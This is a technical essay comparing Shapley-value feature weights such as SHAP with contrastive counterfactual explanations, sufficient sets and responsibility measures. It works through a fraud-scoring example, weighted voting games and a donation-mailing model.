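| Required change Δ | Explanations | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 |
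|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 11 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| above 11, up to 20 | {3}, {1, 2} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| above 20, up to 21 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| above 21, up to 22 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A drop of 10 takes only one replacement, while a drop of 21 takes two. The weights are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the weights couldn't tell the cases apart.

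A feature's weight for the score is the sum, over all regimes, of the regime's width times the feature's weight for the decision there. For feature 3 this gives 11 × 1/3 + 9 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 0 = 10, and for features 1 and 2 it gives 6 each. The score weight of 10 therefore combines a range of thresholds where the location is enough by itself with a range where it makes no difference.

Decision weights can jump even when features don't interact. Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014), in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, use Shapley values to measure the power of political parties. In their example, two parties have 50 seats each and a third has 20. Any two can form a majority, so each party has a value of 1/3. If the parliament raises the number of votes needed to pass a bill, these values stay the same up to 70. At 71, the small party can no longer help either large party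 pass a bill, and its value falls to zero. At 101, a bill needs all three parties, and each has a value of 1/3 again. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) notes that even tiny changes to the number of votes required can change these values sharply.

### The same weights for different decisions

Fernández-Loría and colleagues give two more scoring functions for which the decision weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. All features of the instance are again 1, and the decision changes when the score falls below 1.

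| Score | Explanations |
|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃ | {1, 2} |
| A₁·A₂ | {1}, {2} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | {1}, {2}, {3} |

Changing the decision requires replacing both feature 1 and feature 2 under the fraud score, but only one of them under the score A₁·A₂. The same ambiguity arises for the loan applicant whose weights stayed at 0.5 when the bank became stricter.

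Under the longest formula, feature 3 has a weight of zero, yet replacing it alone changes the decision. Restoring it raises the score by 1 in two of the six orders, lowers it by 1 in two others and has no effect in the remaining two, so the average is zero. Effects can cancel like this only if the score drop is not monotone. When it is monotone, a weight of zero means that the feature never has any effect.

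SHAP, the most widely used software for such weights, usually compares an input with averages over many inputs instead of with one replacement value. Positive and negative effects can still cancel. In Marques-Silva's regression tree, x₁ is in the contrastive explanation for every δ that has one, but its SHAP value is 0. Learning that x₁ = 1 lowers the average output from 0.81 to 0.5 if we know nothing else about the input, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 if we already know that x₃ = 2.

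The values for x₂ and x₃ are −0.0625 and −0.25. Marques-Silva considers these misleading too, because neither feature is in the explanation at the chosen δ. That criticism is less convincing, since both features are in the explanation when δ is large enough. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of features from four up, some yes/no function has a feature with zero weight that is in an explanation and a feature with nonzero weight that is in none.

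Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the quantity that SHAP averages, not the Shapley value itself. They replace it with one based on a logical definition of explanation. One such quantity is 1 if the known features guarantee an output similar to the original, and 0 otherwise. With this quantity, x₁ gets all the weight in the regression tree when δ is below 0.5. From 0.5 to just under 1.75, x₁ and x₃ get half each, and from 1.75 to just under 4, all three features get a third each. x₁ no longer gets zero, but the weights now depend on the threshold, as explanations do.

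### A donation mailing

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also compare weights with explanations for a system that uses two models. The data come from a veterans' organisation that asks for donations by post. One model predicts the probability that a household will donate, and the other predicts how much it would give. The system multiplies the two predictions and writes to the 5% of households with the highest results.

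For one of these households, the search found six explanations, all of which contain the average size of its past gifts and the size of its latest gift. Both are above the population average. The smallest explanation has three features and the others have four. But the average past gift has a negative SHAP value in the model that predicts the amount, which suggests that it counted against writing to the household. The feature for male veterans has one of the largest weights but is in none of the six explanations.

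The researchers attribute this to averaging. One large negative effect can outweigh several small positive ones, even if the positive ones are what matter for this decision. The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because the negative weight comes from only one of the two models, and the average past gift might also raise the predicted probability of a donation. We can't tell from the separate models' weights whether the feature affects the mailing decision, but we can by replacing it in the whole system.

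### The case for weights

Weights serve a different purpose, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge. They divide up a score, which is useful when the score itself matters, such as when a bank investigates the highest-scoring transactions first. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, point out that SHAP values add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average score, not to the change that would alter the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a trade-off in which counterfactuals are truer to the model, while weights generalise better to other examples.

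In practice, contrastive explanations and SHAP weights partly agree on which inputs matter. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average. They then took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP weights and found an overlap of 40%. Two random selections of 60 pixels from an image of 784 would overlap by about 8%.

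Meulemeester and colleagues combine the two approaches by calculating Shapley values only for the changes within one counterfactual explanation. In the fraud example, this divides the 22-point drop from {1, 2} into 11 points for each feature. It divides the 21-point drop from {1, 3} into 6 for feature 1 and 15 for feature 3, so feature 1's weight depends on which explanation it is in.

Another argument for weights is that a decision has only one set but may have many explanations, which could confuse people. For tree ensembles on six datasets, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues found that predictions averaged between 2 and 67 contrastive explanations each, depending on the dataset. Listing explanations at several thresholds would add more. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a system can rank explanations by relevance and show only the best. But Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021),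 in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, object that showing only a few discards much of the information.

The evidence on what people find easier is mixed. Meulemeester and colleagues cite a study in which consumers preferred weights, and suspect this was because counterfactuals lacked good charts. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite another in which few data scientists could accurately describe what the charts in tools such as SHAP showed.

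Weights are not always unique in practice either, because software often estimates them from a sample of feature combinations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times for the 34-year-old Facebook user who received an advertisement for people over 50, and only Paul McCartney was among the top three Likes every time. The top three became consistent only when they used eight times as many samples.

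### Patterns across thresholds

If the score drop is monotone, the full lists of explanations at every threshold determine the drop for every set of features. A set's drop is the largest Δ for which it contains an explanation. In the fraud example, {1, 3} contains {3}, which explains drops of up to 20, and is itself an explanation for larger drops, up to 21, so its drop is 21. We could calculate the Shapley values from these lists, but not the lists from the Shapley values.

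An analyst will usually have much less, perhaps one smallest explanation at each of a few thresholds. Each pattern in such a record has more than one possible cause:

| Where the feature appears | One possible cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| at every threshold | it is the largest term in a sum | it multiplies all the other features |
| only for small changes | it amplifies other features | it has a separate effect that is too small for the next threshold |
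| only for large changes | it is a small term in a sum | it repeats information in another feature |
| only with other features | it repeats information in another feature | replacing it raises the score unless another feature changes too |

Replacing a feature that is in the explanation at every threshold may remove the whole score or only a small part of it. In the additive model with contributions of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the strongest feature is in the ranking's explanation for every drop, and replacing it alone removes 5 of the 11 points. Replacing a feature that multiplies everything else would remove the whole score. If the score is the maximum of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the largest feature is again in every explanation, but replacing it alone lowers the score by only 2. The minimum size, k(Δ), stays at 1 for the multiplier and rises in the other two models, so it helps narrow down how the features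 combine but doesn't determine it.

A feature may drop out of the smallest explanation as the required change grows. The foreign location in the fraud example drops out above 21 because it only amplifies the warning signs. In the earlier prompt with a repeated fact, sentence c drops out above 4, although its effect doesn't depend on the other sentences. It returns above 10, but an analyst who stopped at 10 would miss this. To tell the two cases apart, we can replace the features in the larger explanation first and then the one that disappeared. Replacing the location then changes nothing, while removing sentence c takes away another 4 points.

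A feature can enter and leave the smallest explanations as the required drop grows, even in a model without interactions. In the same additive model, the feature that contributes 1 point is in a smallest explanation for drops of up to 1, from just above 5 to 6, from just above 8 to 9, and above 10. The sign of interaction is that you can't pick one smallest explanation for each drop so that each contains those for smaller drops. For the fraud score, {3} is the only smallest explanation for a drop of 15 and {1, 2} is the only one for 22, so these two thresholds prove that the score is neither additive nor an increasing function of an additive score. Nested explanations don't rule out interactions, because many models with interactions produce them too.

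An input that appears only for large changes may be weak or redundant. A feature that contributes 1 point out of 11 ranks last, so it enters the explanation only for drops above 10 points. The two sentences that repeat a fact also appear only for larger changes. Removing just one of them has no effect, whereas replacing the weak feature always lowers the score by 1 point.

At a single threshold, a feature may appear only in combination with others because its own effect is too small, as could be true of the average past gift in the mailing example. Testing smaller drops would help to tell whether this is the reason, because any feature that lowers the score by itself is an explanation for a small enough drop. If a feature never appears alone, however small the drop, then replacing it alone either leaves the score unchanged or raises it. The feature may repeat information found in others,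 or its effect may change direction when others are replaced too. Suppose a score is 5, replacing *a* raises it to 8, replacing *b* lowers it to 4, and replacing both lowers it to 0. Then *a* is in an explanation only together with *b*.

A feature may also be missing from every explanation at every threshold. If the score drop is monotone, replacing such a feature never changes the score. If it is not monotone, replacing the feature may raise the score, as with the loan applicant's low debt ratio.

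### Sets that preserve the output

A set of features is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the score change below Δ when we replace everything else. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues prove that minimal sufficient sets and explanations determine each other when features may take any value. Each minimal sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every explanation, and each explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. Marques-Silva extends the result from classes to numerical outputs with a required change.

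The same holds for fixed replacement values if the score drop is monotone. Keeping a set K preserves the output exactly when the features outside K are not a valid set. With a monotone drop, this means that they contain no explanation, so every explanation must have at least one feature in K. In the fraud example, this gives:

| Required change Δ | Explanations | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
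| up to 11 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| above 11, up to 20 | {3}, {1, 2} | {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| above 20, up to 21 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| above 21, up to 22 | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |

As Δ rises, the smallest explanation grows from one feature to two, and the smallest sufficient set shrinks from three to one. In the earlier model with twelve features worth 1 point each, an explanation for a drop of 6 has six features and a minimal sufficient set has seven. For a drop of 12, the explanation has twelve features and a minimal sufficient set has one.

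More generally, if replacing all n features achieves the required change, the sizes of the smallest explanation and the smallest sufficient set add up to at most n + 1. If the smallest sufficient set has s features, then no set of s − 1 features is sufficient, so replacing any n − s + 1 features achieves the change. The smallest explanation therefore has at most n − s + 1 features.

A feature that is an explanation by itself must be in every sufficient set. The foreign location is one such feature for a drop of 15. At any given threshold, the explanations and the minimal sufficient sets contain the same features overall, so a feature missing from all the explanations is also missing from all the minimal sufficient sets.

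Without monotonicity, the relationship can fail, and a sufficient set may share no feature with some explanations. Under the longest of the three scoring functions, {1}, {2} and {3} are all explanations, so the relationship would require a sufficient set to contain all three features. But {1} is sufficient by itself, because keeping only feature 1 leaves the score at 1.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues that a sufficient set or a necessary set alone can give an incomplete picture. For a drop of 22 in the fraud example, {1} is sufficient, but someone who saw only that set would not learn about the other warning sign. The paper proposes searching for a single set that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, with a weight that controls how much each counts.

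The paper's "necessary" sets must bring the output to within ε of the model's average output, while its sufficient sets must keep the output within ε of the original. The paper proves that two such sets share a feature if ε is less than half the distance between the original and average outputs, and if adding features to such a set never disqualifies it. Suppose that replacing more features never makes the drop in output smaller. If the two sets had no feature in common, the necessary set would lie outside the sufficient one, so replacing it could move the output by at most ε, which is too little to bring it within ε of the average.

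### Responsibility depends on the margin

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a related measure for causes in general. A cause's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter could reverse the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

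The score here is the number of votes for the candidate, who loses with five or fewer. After an 11–0 win, the score must drop by 6 to reverse the result, so any six voters are an explanation. If the rules required eight votes to win, a drop of 4 would be enough, and each voter's responsibility would be 1/4 even though the votes were the same.

Biradar and colleagues apply this measure to features. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest irreducible set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does. They prove that for yes/no outcomes with a monotone measure of each set's effect, this is the only index that meets five conditions, including that a feature ranks higher if the smallest irreducible set containing it is smaller. In the fraud example, features 1 and 2 each have responsibilities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 in the four regimes, while feature 3 has 1, 1, 1/2 and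 0.

Unlike the Shapley values for the decision, responsibility distinguishes a drop of 10 from a drop of 21, but it doesn't show which features form an explanation together. Every feature has a responsibility of 1/2 for a drop of 21, and still would if {1, 3} were not an explanation. Biradar and colleagues also consider counting how many explanations contain each feature. For a drop of 15, this count is the same for all three features, although only feature 3 is enough alone.

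An input may have low responsibility because it has a backup, not because it is unimportant. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to check how well a system tolerates faults. If each component has a responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive two failures.

Responsibility also depends on which alternatives we allow. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who both support the winner, one with 1,000 votes and the other with one. If the first voter can split the votes 500–500, the second can decide the election and has a responsibility of 1/2. If the first has to cast all 1,000 votes together, the second can never affect the result and has a responsibility of 0.

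### Do these sets show what drives a model?

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs that "causally drives the decision". This is true within the comparison the analyst has set up, but the analyst has usually made three choices that affect which inputs appear to drive the decision.

One is the replacement value. Suppose a bank compares the flagged transaction with this customer's usual ones, and the customer is nearly always abroad. The replacement value for feature 3, the foreign location, is then 1, the value it already has. The foreign location therefore disappears from the explanations at every threshold. Replacing either warning sign lowers the score by 11 and replacing both lowers it by 22, so the score appears additive. Comparing more thresholds would not reveal the problem, and neither would Shapley values, which become 11, 11 and 0.

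The analyst may also choose which explanation to show. For a drop of 15, the bank could name either the foreign location or the two warning signs, and these explanations have no feature in common. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) warns that counterfactuals of similar size often change different features, which matters when a firm uses them to show that it complies with a rule. Showing a sufficient set as well would make it harder to hide a feature. Any sufficient set for a drop of 15 must include the location, though it may leave out one of the warning signs.

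If there is only a score to explain and no decision, the last choice is the threshold. A bank could then explain a drop of 22 to avoid mentioning the location, or a drop of 15 to emphasise it.

If an explanation covers all the thresholds, the bank can no longer choose among sets and thresholds. For this transaction, it could say that replacing the location lowers the score by 20 of its 22 points, replacing either warning sign lowers it by 11, and replacing both warning signs lowers it by all 22. The customer could then see that both the location and the warning signs matter to the score. These figures would still depend on comparing the transaction with a domestic one that has no warning signs.
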